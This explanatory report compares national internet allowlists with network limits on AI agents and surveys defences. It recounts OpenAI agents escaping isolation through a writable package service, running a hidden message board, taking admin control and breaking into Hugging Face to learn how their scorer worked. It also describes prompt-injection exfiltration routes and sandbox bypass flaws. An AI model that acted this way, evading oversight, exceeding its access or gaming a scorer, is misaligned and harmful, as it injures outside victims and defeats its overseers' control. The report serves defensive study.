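The table shows what people could still use in each phase. The last column matters as much as the others, because much of the evidence comes from users' accounts.

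| Phase | What failed | What still worked for some people | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Many VPNs | Some circumvention tools; GitHub, as a place to exchange messages | One rented server inside Iran; user reports |
| 8 to 26 January 2026 | Nearly everything that used an ordinary connection | Smuggled satellite terminals; short-range messaging between phones | Traffic measured from abroad; press reports |
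| 26 January to 28 February | Many VPNs, including Psiphon | More VPNs than before; Tor; relays on approved addresses | Volunteers' tests; user reports |
| 28 February to 25 May | Most people's access of any kind, at first | Access sold by the gigabyte; satellite; connections for approved users | Ten interviews |

Aceto and colleagues conclude that an allowlist defeats virtually all circumvention over a country's own internet connections. Their strongest evidence is the January shutdown, when there was hardly any permitted traffic to hide in. The allowlist that followed let more circumvention through. On 27 January, users reported that more VPNs were working than in the first days of the shutdown. Filterwatch suspects that the government had permitted some of them. It also describes advanced users who set up relays inside approved address ranges, which took more skill than most people had.

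What happened with GitHub in June is the clearest warning for people who run AI agents. Anonymous and colleagues report that GitHub stayed reachable through an approved address, and that Iranians used it to talk to one another, mostly about getting around the restrictions. Approving a code-sharing site had also given people a public message board.

Other routes avoided the filter entirely. Civil rights organisations had helped smuggle about 50,000 Starlink satellite terminals into Iran since 2022. The government jammed the signal, causing up to 80% data loss in some areas but barely affecting others. Noghteha, an app that passes messages directly between nearby phones, recorded more than 72,000 downloads from 8 to 10 January. That figure may not reflect its use in Iran, where hardly anyone had a connection to download it with for most of those three days. No independent reviewer had checked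 the app's security.

After 28 February, people could often buy access that they could not get through technical skill alone. Payande reports that informal sellers charged 4 to 7 million rials per gigabyte for custom connection settings, 40 to 70 times the prewar price of about 100,000. He suspects these connections ran through a small number of controlled gateways. If so, someone with approved access was probably reselling it.

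These findings deserve less confidence than their number suggests. Volunteers could hardly run or submit any tests during the January shutdown, so researchers largely inferred from the lack of traffic that circumvention tools had failed. Aceto and colleagues say that no tool using ordinary connections could work, while Filterwatch says only that most were useless. Many of the published reports also reuse the same few sets of measurements, so they don't independently confirm each other. Filterwatch also reports that the authorities arrested or summoned Iranian network specialists, some of the people best placed to explain what had happened.

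### Russia's mobile allowlist

Russia began shutting down mobile internet regularly in May 2025, saying that Ukrainian drones used mobile networks to navigate. That September, it introduced a list of services that would keep working during shutdowns, known in Russia as the "white list". According to Mediazona, the list began with 57 websites, including the state services portal Gosuslugi, the search company Yandex and the largest online marketplaces.

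Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) reports that the list had more than 900 services by November 2026. That is about 16 times as many as 14 months earlier, although the earlier count was of websites, not services. The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026) cites a monitoring project that had found the system in 77 regions by August.

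The shutdowns were supposed to be temporary, but in much of the country, restricting mobile internet to the list became normal. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) gives figures for July from Vigo, a maker of network-monitoring software, which analysed about a billion mobile sessions.

| Area | Sessions without restrictions, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Central Federal District, which includes Moscow | 30.5% |
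| Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod, on the Ukrainian border | About 12% |
| Moscow and the surrounding region | About 49% |
| St Petersburg | 43.9% |

In Bryansk, the unrestricted share had fallen by 70.6 percentage points in six months. Nationally, more than 60% of mobile sessions in the first half of 2026 had some restriction, according to CNews' *Вместо миллиарда сайтов доступны несколько десятков* (2026). The restriction was usually but not always the allowlist, so Vigo's figures may slightly overstate the allowlist's reach. They also count sessions rather than people or hours.

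In December 2025, *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (Kolomychenko, 2025) called it unlikely that allowlists would become the norm in the near future, because they would paralyse the economy. Russia could go further than that on mobile networks partly because people could still use home and public Wi-Fi. Mediazona quotes a description of life under the shutdowns as "running from Wi-Fi to Wi-Fi".

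### Addresses or names

Going by the few tests that users have published, Russia's filter seems to check IP addresses, while an agent's egress proxy usually checks host names.

On 5 November 2025, a user of the technology forum Habr tested 26 sites over one carrier's mobile network, and 11 loaded. Name lookups worked even for banned sites such as Facebook, but connections to the sites that didn't load never opened. A program announces the site's name only after a connection opens, so the filter had apparently rejected these connections by address. In September, users on a forum had tested this more directly by changing the announced name. According to Lantern's summary of their results, access depended only on the address.

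Neither test is strong evidence alone. The first covered one carrier for 13 minutes, and the second was an informal discussion among users of two carriers. But the government has since tried to fix a problem with filtering by address.

A listed service may share its address with other customers of the same hosting company or CDN, and the filter then lets them all through. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) describes a letter in which the ministry asked these companies to move listed services to separate blocks of addresses. Russia's security service, the FSB, had approved the plan. Separate addresses would not prevent a second problem, which a source described to the news outlet RBC. A site could pass the initial check as an online shop and later offer a VPN instead.

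Domain fronting worked because the filter trusted a name on a shared server. Russia's filter trusted the shared address instead, so Russia had to ask hosting companies to reorganise their networks. An operator who allowlists a CDN's address ranges has the same problem, while allowlisting host names avoids the simplest version of it.

The Habr test also showed that approval didn't guarantee access. Gosuslugi was on the official list but failed in the same way as Facebook. The sites of four other telecoms companies also failed this way, while the carrier's own site loaded. Kolomychenko also reports malfunctions on approved sites.

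The case of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is more prominent but less certain. Aris, citing CNews, says that Sberbank would not load in late July even though it was supposed to be available. CNews itself wrote on 5 August that Sberbank's services were still missing from the lists. A customer whose banking app wouldn't load couldn't have told whether the bank was missing from the lists or was on them and still failing to load.

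### What listed services had to accept

A place on the list became valuable, and the government attached conditions to it. A service generally had to keep its servers in Russia and stop users from hiding their addresses. The FSB also demanded that several major banks install equipment giving it access to communications data. Mediazona reports that banks that didn't comply lost their chance to be listed.

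In March 2026, Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told more than twenty large internet companies to turn away customers who were using VPNs. They had until 15 April to comply, and those that refused risked losing their place on the allowlist. The ministry later sent them a manual on detecting VPN use. The order extended the allowlist's effect beyond the shutdowns, because a VPN user could now lose access to a bank or shop even on an unrestricted home connection. Mediazona expected limited success, since iPhones give apps little information about VPNs and VPN developers could adapt.

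An operator can't set conditions like these for GitHub or a public package registry, but can choose only among the restrictions the service already offers.

The selection process remained unclear. In December 2025, companies had no official way to apply. By October 2026, a service needed a proposal from the relevant federal ministry and had to satisfy the security agencies, according to CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026). The digital ministry was drafting a single set of rules at the time, partly because businesses kept complaining. Mobile carriers also kept their own lists and could add partners and their own services to them, so the available sites varied by carrier.

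### What strictness bought and what it cost

Zair-Bek (2026), in *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia*, argues that even perfectly disguised VPN traffic fails under an allowlist, because the filter rejects the VPN's unlisted server whatever the traffic looks like. An agent's operator gets the same advantage, which removes much of the need for the traffic analysis that occupied censors for years.

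The evader then needs a helper at a permitted destination, and some in Russia evidently found one. CNews reports that the FSB objected to the selection process because VPN services and banned content were operating on the infrastructure of listed sites. The FSB had reasons to want a tighter list, and nobody has published a count of these services. Still, the ministry's letter to hosting companies suggests the problem was real.

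People in the two countries could still get past the allowlists through permitted platforms where they could write, relays on approved or shared addresses, connections resold by approved users, and networks outside the filter. An agent's operator can usually rule out outside networks such as satellites and neighbours' Wi-Fi, because an agent in a data centre has no radio. But software can also provide a connection that the allowlist doesn't cover, as the connectors in the hosted version of Claude Code do.

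Russia's strict controls may not have achieved their stated aim. Mediazona notes that drone strikes continued in southern Russia despite the shutdowns. There might have been more strikes without them, but no public data show whether this is true.

The costs are easier to see. In March 2026, Moscow businesses lost 3 to 5 billion roubles in five days, according to a Kommersant estimate that Zair-Bek cites. Couriers stopped working, and card terminals in cafes and shops failed. Mobile data use fell by 22% nationally in the first half of the year, and by 40% in Voronezh, Ivanovo, Kursk and Krasnodar. Customers were paying for data packages they couldn't fully use, and more of them began switching carriers.

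The list was also hard to maintain. Kolomychenko counted more than 6 million companies and sole traders in Russia, most with their own websites, services or apps. Many depended on foreign hosting, security certificates or software updates, so listing a company's own site might not be enough to keep it working. Entries also go out of date when a company changes its address or hosting provider.

The list has 900 services, about one for every 6,700 of those businesses, yet Shadayev said in November that it had almost reached the carriers' technical limit.

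An operator faces the same kind of work on a far smaller scale, but Davidovich and colleagues' benchmark showed that even a long developer list can miss many of the domains that tasks need.

### Why the exceptions kept growing

The pressure is towards adding entries, because a company left off the list has trouble immediately and can complain, while a bad entry may cause no visible harm until someone misuses it, and the harm may never be traced to whoever asked for it. Russia's process let many people ask. Kommersant reports that the ministry starts with popular Russian sites, then considers proposals from federal and regional authorities. Carriers also add their own entries. The security agencies must approve the official entries, but the FSB's complaints suggest that this check missed a lot.

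Iran faced the same pressure more suddenly when the January shutdown threatened the income of 10 million people who depended on the digital economy, so the government had to choose which foreign services to restore first. Its choices made economic sense, but they included email and GitHub, which let users exchange information with people abroad.

Both countries also considered exceptions for people instead of sites. In April, the head of the Russian carrier Beeline proposed giving full access to subscribers whom the company could confidently identify as real people and applying the list only to doubtful devices. Meduza's *Beeline CEO proposes limiting mobile internet restrictions to subscribers flagged as suspicious* (2026) quotes him as saying that carriers had good data for this. Iran went further with its screened SIM cards. Such exceptions reduce the damage to trusted users, but they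 also give those users access worth selling or stealing. An operator who gives one trusted agent wider network access than the others creates a similar risk, because the others may be able to send their data through it.

Russia may find all this harder to control than Iran does. Zair-Bek points out that Russia has thousands of independent telecoms companies and dozens of points where their networks meet, while Iran can act at a few gateways. An operator with a single egress proxy is closer to Iran's position. Unlike either government, it can also give each agent job its own allowlist, so that an exception added for one job can expire when that job ends.

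## What have agents done at their network boundaries?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got past their network restrictions without being told to. They got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This case has the fullest public record of its kind. Other evidence comes from a benchmark that recorded how coding agents reacted to blocked requests during more routine work, and from security researchers who tricked agents into leaking data.

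### How OpenAI's agents reached the internet

OpenAI trains and tests its models in isolated environments. According to its technical report on the incident, some of these jobs were meant to run without internet access. The agents got software packages through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents would not have to contact the public registries directly. But the agents could write to this copy, and it could reach the internet.

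On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could do this without exploiting a software flaw.

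By 26 May, agents had used information in the notes to help find a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. A month later they used another flaw to gain administrator control of the service. On 4 July, they overloaded it and it stopped working, which led OpenAI to investigate.

OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and brought a rebuilt copy online early the next day. It removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the functions the agents had exploited. It also cleared the message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents' first three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the service came back, an agent reached a public website. That afternoon, agents started a new message board in a different part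 of Artifactory.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes | No reported response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw some of this activity at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Responders traced an alert to the agents but let the evaluation continue |
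| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service | Rebuilt it and blocked the known routes |
| 8–9 July | Started a new board and found a new way out | No reported response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported response |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the evaluation and connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

### The missed alerts

OpenAI had several chances to stop this before its agents attacked another company. The internal team that noticed the activity in May saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the internal network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop.

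In early July, responders found that the agents had taken control of the service and fixed the flaws that had allowed it. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI didn't learn of its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found that they held the stolen logins that Hugging Face had already replaced.

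OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, before it knew of the link to Hugging Face. Early on 20 July, it disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that they had created. It cut off access to Artifactory and later removed it from the environment as part of a wider redesign.

People saw the warning signs at least three times but either let the activity continue or fixed only the flaws they had found, so the problem wasn't a lack of logs.

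### How many agents took part, and why

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An agent could find the board without being recruited when it searched the package service for a way around its own problem.

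About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards absent.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

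Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. This may be partly the same effect, since an agent stuck on a hard task works longer and has more time to find the board.

OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. METR found that within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had got each answer, though as far as METR could tell, it didn't. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

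Supplying what a blocked agent needs would have helped in May, when files were missing, but not when an agent had an impossible task. In that case, the operator would have had to remove the task or let the agent report that it couldn't be done.

METR's explanation of the motive is less certain than its count of the agents. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says OpenAI confirmed the count. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that this model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

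### Where the incident resembles censorship evasion

The agents used Artifactory much as Iranians used GitHub in June 2025, as a permitted service for sharing software where they also discussed ways around the restrictions. Artifactory had several of the properties that make an allowlist entry risky: agents could write to it, other agents could read what they wrote, and it could fetch outside addresses.

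The agents also shared their discoveries, as users of circumvention tools do. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally made public, and posted them on the board. The next day, an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. After another agent reproduced this and posted the result, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

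Censors had to pose as users to learn of new routes. The agents' messages, by contrast, were stored on OpenAI's own server, yet the July board lasted 12 days.

OpenAI's agents were back on the internet two days after the block, whereas developers of tools such as Shadowsocks began releasing fixes about ten weeks after China introduced its filter for random-looking traffic. OpenAI had blocked particular functions but left the service running because agents still needed packages. Censors who tried to block part of a useful platform had a similar problem.

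One reason for the speed may be the agents' training. OpenAI notes that it trained the July agents while the first board and the route to the internet existed. Its review also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Wiping an agent's files and starting a new agent does not remove a habit that the model learned in training.

### Where it differs

Most circumvention tools disguise forbidden traffic so that a working filter will let it through. OpenAI's agents instead exploited flaws in Artifactory, a service they were allowed to use, including some flaws that its maker didn't know about. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls correctly blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through Artifactory. Better detection of disguised traffic would have done little to prevent this.

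The closest parallel in censorship evasion is Geneva, which searched for mistakes in how a filter interpreted a connection. But Geneva only changed the traffic it sent, while the agents gained administrator control of the service between them and the internet, once in June and twice in July. Operators therefore have to consider how secure each permitted service is as well as what it allows by design, especially if their agents are good at hacking.

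The agents also arranged their own outside help. In late May, agents on an unrelated job with limited web access set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service, using logins that the company's users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack. In July, agents stored files in a stranger's account on another service and relayed traffic through a server that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. An agent that can find and use other people's logins is therefore less limited by the lack of an accomplice than it seems.

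OpenAI could also shut down the evading agents, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model and models derived from it.

These agents were taking a hacking test with safeguards turned off, so we can't tell from the incident how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same. But the first notes in May came from agents doing much more ordinary tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and had also described Anthropic agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. It isn't clear how many of these incidents involved getting past a network restriction.

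### How coding agents respond to blocked requests

The benchmark by Davidovich and colleagues better reflects routine work. The team tested 12 coding agents, each a model and the software that runs it, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three sets of rules.

In the loosest setting, agents had administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. The middle setting removed only the administrator rights. The strict setting also made most of the file system read-only and sent all traffic through a proxy with the 205-entry allowlist. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they learned of each one only when something failed.

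Under the strict rules, the success rates of all 12 agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its average cost rose by far the most.

The next table covers the 82 tasks that the team showed were possible under the strict rules.

| Rules | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
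|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Losing administrator rights reduced success by 5.6 points, while adding the allowlist and the read-only files reduced it by only another 1.8. This suggests that a broad allowlist causes few additional task failures. But the team never tested the allowlist alone, and it might have caused more failures if the agents had kept their administrator rights.

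Six of the other seven tasks were impossible because they required changes to protected folders. The seventh was impossible because it needed a file from Hugging Face, which agents couldn't reach over the network. Agents still passed that task 13 times by giving the expected number, possibly from memory.

Of the 2,051 runs under the strict rules with complete records, 500 (24%) included at least one network refusal. Those 500 runs averaged 10.5 network refusals each, and one had 171. Network refusals made up 90.5% of all blocked actions.

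About 62% of the network refusals came from repeat attempts to reach a destination the proxy had already refused in the same run. Package installers often retry automatically, so the models didn't necessarily initiate these repeats.

Agents that kept trying often found what they needed elsewhere on the allowlist. One task required a package for the statistical language R, and in 31 of 36 runs the proxy blocked the main source of R packages. The agents tried other sources until they found the package in a permitted operating-system repository. The team also read 200 runs of two tasks and found that blocked agents nearly always built the missing tools themselves or looked for substitute data. This extra work accounted for most of the added cost.

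An operator would want a blocked agent to behave this way, but evaders also find a way out by looking for a permitted site that can do the job of a forbidden one. The team didn't report whether any agent tried to defeat the proxy itself.

Refusals are also less useful as a warning of evasion because ordinary runs produce so many. At the rates in this benchmark, 1,000 ordinary runs would produce about 2,560 network refusals, spread over roughly 240 runs, and a person looking for evasion would have to search through all of them. But five tasks produced just over half of all blocked actions, so an operator could probably prevent many of these refusals by providing approved sources for a few jobs.

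### Leaks that researchers have demonstrated

Security researchers have also shown that outsiders can trick agents into sending data past a restriction. In these demonstrations, a person wrote the malicious instructions and set up a place to receive the data. The demonstrations prove that a route was open, but not that an agent would use it unprompted or that criminals had used it.

Two of the routes used DNS lookups instead of web connections. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a security blog post, describes how text planted in a file made Claude Code send out an access key through DNS lookups. Claude Code normally asked for approval before running commands, but it ran a few lookup tools without asking because it treated them as harmless. The researcher reported the problem on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June.

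The researcher found the weakness by giving Claude the list of commands that needed no approval and asking it to look for a way around the restriction. Claude picked out the lookup tools. A person directed the search, but it shows that a model can analyse the rules of its own sandbox.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a similar route out of the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026 and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it maliciously.

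Other demonstrations used a permitted service. Claude's environment for running code allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which programs use to reach its models and file storage. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed that an attacker could use this access to steal a user's private data. Anthropic at first called the report a model safety issue, outside the scope of its vulnerability reporting programme. It accepted the report as a valid security issue on 30 October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*.

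The same weakness turned up less than three months later in Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how PromptArmor made the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the login issued for the current session. Anthropic could add this check because it runs both the agent and the service. An operator can't count on every outside service to offer a similar check.

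Sometimes the allowlist itself didn't work. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox, both present from its general release on 20 October 2025. One made a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allow all of it instead. Anthropic fixed it on 26 November.

The other flaw lasted more than five months, until 31 March 2026. The proxy and the operating system could interpret a specially written host name differently, so the proxy approved a permitted site while the computer connected to another. Domain fronting also depended on two systems using different names for one request. But TLS inspection might not catch this mismatch, because it occurred before the encrypted connection began.

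Anthropic said it had found and fixed the second flaw before the researcher Aonan Guan reported it on 3 April. Guan objected that the company hadn't mentioned this flaw in the release notes, and that it had attached the public notice of the earlier one to a software library that most Claude Code users had never heard of. Teams that relied on the setting to block all traffic could therefore have spent five weeks with no network restriction and never found out.

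## Which defences held up, and which can an agent's operator use?

Cutting the connection has the best record of any defence against censorship evasion. During Iran's near-total shutdown in January 2026, hardly anyone could reach the outside internet over an ordinary connection. A state can't keep its network cut off for long, but an operator can often keep an agent offline, because many coding jobs need the network only while they install software.

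An operator who turns off an agent's internet access may still leave it a way out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through a package service that did. OpenAI now says that blocking direct access isn't enough if agents can reach and exploit shared services that have their own connections. The operator therefore has to check every internal service the agent can still reach.

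Google, Amazon and Microsoft closed another major route when they stopped allowing domain fronting. Censors couldn't make that decision for them, and neither can an agent's operator, though the operator can drop a provider from its allowlist.

Most jobs need only partial access to a site, so the operator has to allow some requests and refuse others. A filter can do that only if it can read the requests.

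### Kazakhstan's attempts to read encrypted traffic

Kazakhstan tried to inspect traffic across the whole country, as a company does on its own network with an inspecting proxy. In November 2015, it amended its communications law to make internet providers use a "national security certificate" for traffic to and from foreign sites. The plan lapsed after several organisations sued, according to *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020). The government had also asked Mozilla to make its Firefox browser trust the certificate automatically. Mozilla refused, partly out of concern that the government would use it to intercept traffic.

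On 17 July 2019, Kazakhstan's government tried again, this time by having providers tell their customers to install a certificate on every phone, tablet and laptop. At least one provider warned that customers without it could have trouble reaching some sites. The certificate let equipment in the network of Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest provider, pose as the site a user was visiting, read the traffic and pass it on.

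The equipment used the unencrypted server name to choose which connections to intercept. Sundara Raman and colleagues tested the 10,000 most popular site names and found 37 that triggered interception, including 20 Google services and seven linked to Facebook. This choice of sites suggested that the purpose was surveillance, although providers had said the certificate would protect people from fraud and hacking. The system covered only part of the country's traffic. The team connected to 6,736 servers in Kazakhstan and saw interception on 7% of them from North America and 24% from inside the country.

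Nobody had to install the certificate, but people who refused lost access to most of the affected sites. Those sites instruct browsers never to accept an untrusted certificate, so users couldn't click past the warning.

The interception ran on and off for 21 days, until 7 August. Two weeks later, Google and Mozilla changed Chrome and Firefox to reject the certificate even if a user had installed it. Apple blocked it too, according to the digital rights group EFF. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and Mozilla block Kazakhstan root CA certificate from Chrome and Firefox*, Google said it was wrong to use this mechanism to intercept "traffic on the public internet".

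In December 2020, Kazakhstan's government tried a new certificate during what it called a cybersecurity exercise. AppleInsider's *Apple, other browser makers block certificate used for surveillance in Kazakhstan* reports that providers had to block foreign sites for users in the capital who hadn't installed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla blocked this certificate too. Mozilla's *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* (2020) urged anyone who had installed it to remove it and change their passwords.

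A representative of the State Technical Service said at the time that the authorities wanted this power because about 70% of the country's traffic was encrypted and they couldn't find banned content in it any other way. OONI, a project that measures censorship, quotes him in its report *Kazakhstan*.

Interception continued on a smaller scale. In measurements from 2021 to 2024, OONI found it on at least 19 networks, affecting at least 14 site names. Mozilla had revoked the certificates involved, so the method didn't work on Firefox users. Providers mostly blocked sites more crudely, by letting a connection time out after the program sent the site's name. In 2015, for example, a court ruled against particular pages on Vice News. Providers can't see which page a reader requests, so they blocked the whole site.

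### Why an operator can inspect what a state could not

Kazakhstan controlled the network but not the browsers, so a few browser makers could defeat its plan with a software update. An agent's operator controls the machine the agent runs on, so the operator can choose the software and install its own certificate before the agent starts, without anyone else's agreement.

Browser makers blocked Kazakhstan's particular certificates but still let users add others. Sundara Raman and colleagues accept that this option is necessary, because many network security products depend on it.

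Anthropic recommends running the proxy outside the agent's sandbox and having the software inside trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs ignore their proxy setting and try to connect directly. Those attempts fail if the sandbox has no other connection, but otherwise the traffic may leave without inspection. One of Anthropic's stricter designs is a virtual machine with no external network connection, only a channel to a proxy on the host computer.

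Inspection also creates new risks. In its first days, Kazakhstan's system issued certificates with keys so short that other governments might have been able to break them. Sundara Raman and colleagues cite research showing that commercial interception products often weaken security. An operator's proxy can read every password and document that passes through it, so it needs at least as much protection as that data.

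Once the proxy can read a request, it can stop domain fronting by refusing any request whose inner name doesn't match the announced one.

A proxy can decrypt a connection to see what a request contains, but it still has to determine whether to let the request out. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page. A proxy that decrypted the connection for an upload like that would find that the files were encrypted too. It could block every upload it can't read, which would be reasonable for an agent that doesn't need to upload files. A few confidential sentences in an ordinary-looking bug report would be harder to catch.

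### Rules on each request

With inspection, an operator can permit only part of a site. For example, a rule can let an agent download packages from a registry but not publish them, or read only two projects on a code-hosting site. Kazakhstan's internet providers couldn't permit only part of Vice News.

NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) describes a product, OpenShell, that combines several rules of this kind. It refuses any destination the operator hasn't listed and allows only particular programs to contact each listed one, so a package installer may contact the registry but an unknown script may not. It can also check the method and path of each request, and it logs every refusal with the program and the reason. The page is marketing and gives no test results. The rule about programs probably works better against a malicious script than against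 the agent, which can usually run the approved program itself.

NVIDIA suggests allowing requests that fetch data and blocking those that submit it. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) treats every request as a possible leak, because the address itself can carry data. It cites OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki. A rule that permits a short list of exact addresses leaves far less room for such leaks than one that permits anything in a large folder.

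Such rules can fail even on a service the operator runs itself, as OpenAI found. Its fixes in early July restricted the kinds of request agents could make to the package service, but within about two days the agents were leaving each other messages in folder names instead of in files. OpenAI evidently didn't know everything the service did with a request, which an operator has to know to write a reliable rule.

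The operator also has to enforce the rules somewhere the agent can't change them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular agent systems that run on users' own computers. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four systems enforced their limits on file access at the same level of privilege as the code that handled incoming text, so one compromise could defeat both. The study excluded coding agents because they usually run in more tightly controlled environments, so the failures may be less common among them.

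### Read-only mirrors

A read-only mirror holds copies of selected packages or projects that an agent can download but not change. With a mirror, the operator doesn't have to allow access to the public registry, where the agent could also publish.

OpenAI's package service was writable and connected to the internet. On 9 July, an agent made it store the agent's own content under the name of a trusted item. The service had interpreted one request in two ways, fetching the content under one name and storing it under another. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job used the false copy.

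A safer design would use two separate systems. The first, which the agent couldn't reach, would fetch packages from outside and check them. The second would serve them to the agent, accept no uploads and have no route to the internet. An agent that took over the second system would find copies of public software there but still couldn't reach the internet.

The main drawback of a mirror is the work of deciding what to copy and keeping it current. A missing package can stop a job, and a mirror will pass on a malicious package if nobody notices it during the copying.

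### Keeping secrets and accounts apart

Anthropic recommends keeping credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox, because an agent can't leak what it has never seen. The agent sends a request without credentials, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the credentials and forwards the request. The agent can instead call a tool outside the sandbox that makes the request, which avoids having to decrypt the agent's traffic. Anthropic also warns that giving an agent read-only access to a folder of code can expose any credentials stored there.

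This protects the password but not everything it gives access to. If the proxy adds a login that can publish to a website, an agent can still publish there without knowing the login. The operator should use an account with as few permissions as the job allows. The proxy should also remove any credentials the agent supplies, since they may belong to an attacker or a stranger.

Giving each job a separate account limits what agents can share, but it protects little if agents can take over the system that issues the accounts. OpenAI's agents kept exchanging messages after the company withdrew their shared login to the package service. On 19 July, agents found key material that other agents had left in a readable part of the service and used it to issue themselves new administrator passes.

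Operators can keep other secrets out of reach too. In SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents, Houlamy and colleagues run the agent's work in one environment and keep the expected answers in another. The grading code can be public, because reading it doesn't reveal the answers. When they attacked the system with agents that had read this code, it rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the attempts it accepted exploited weak tests in the original tasks.

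That might have removed one motive for the July attack, since METR concluded that OpenAI's agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. But Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that none of the testing frameworks they compared, including their own, fully prevents an agent from misusing its authorized access.

### Tracking which data may leave

An allowlist allows or blocks a website regardless of whether the agent has just read a public manual or a confidential contract. Kim and colleagues built FLOWSH, a shell that takes into account what the agent has already read.

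FLOWSH gives each file and website two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read anything made from both:

{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

If either source is untrusted, the result is untrusted too.

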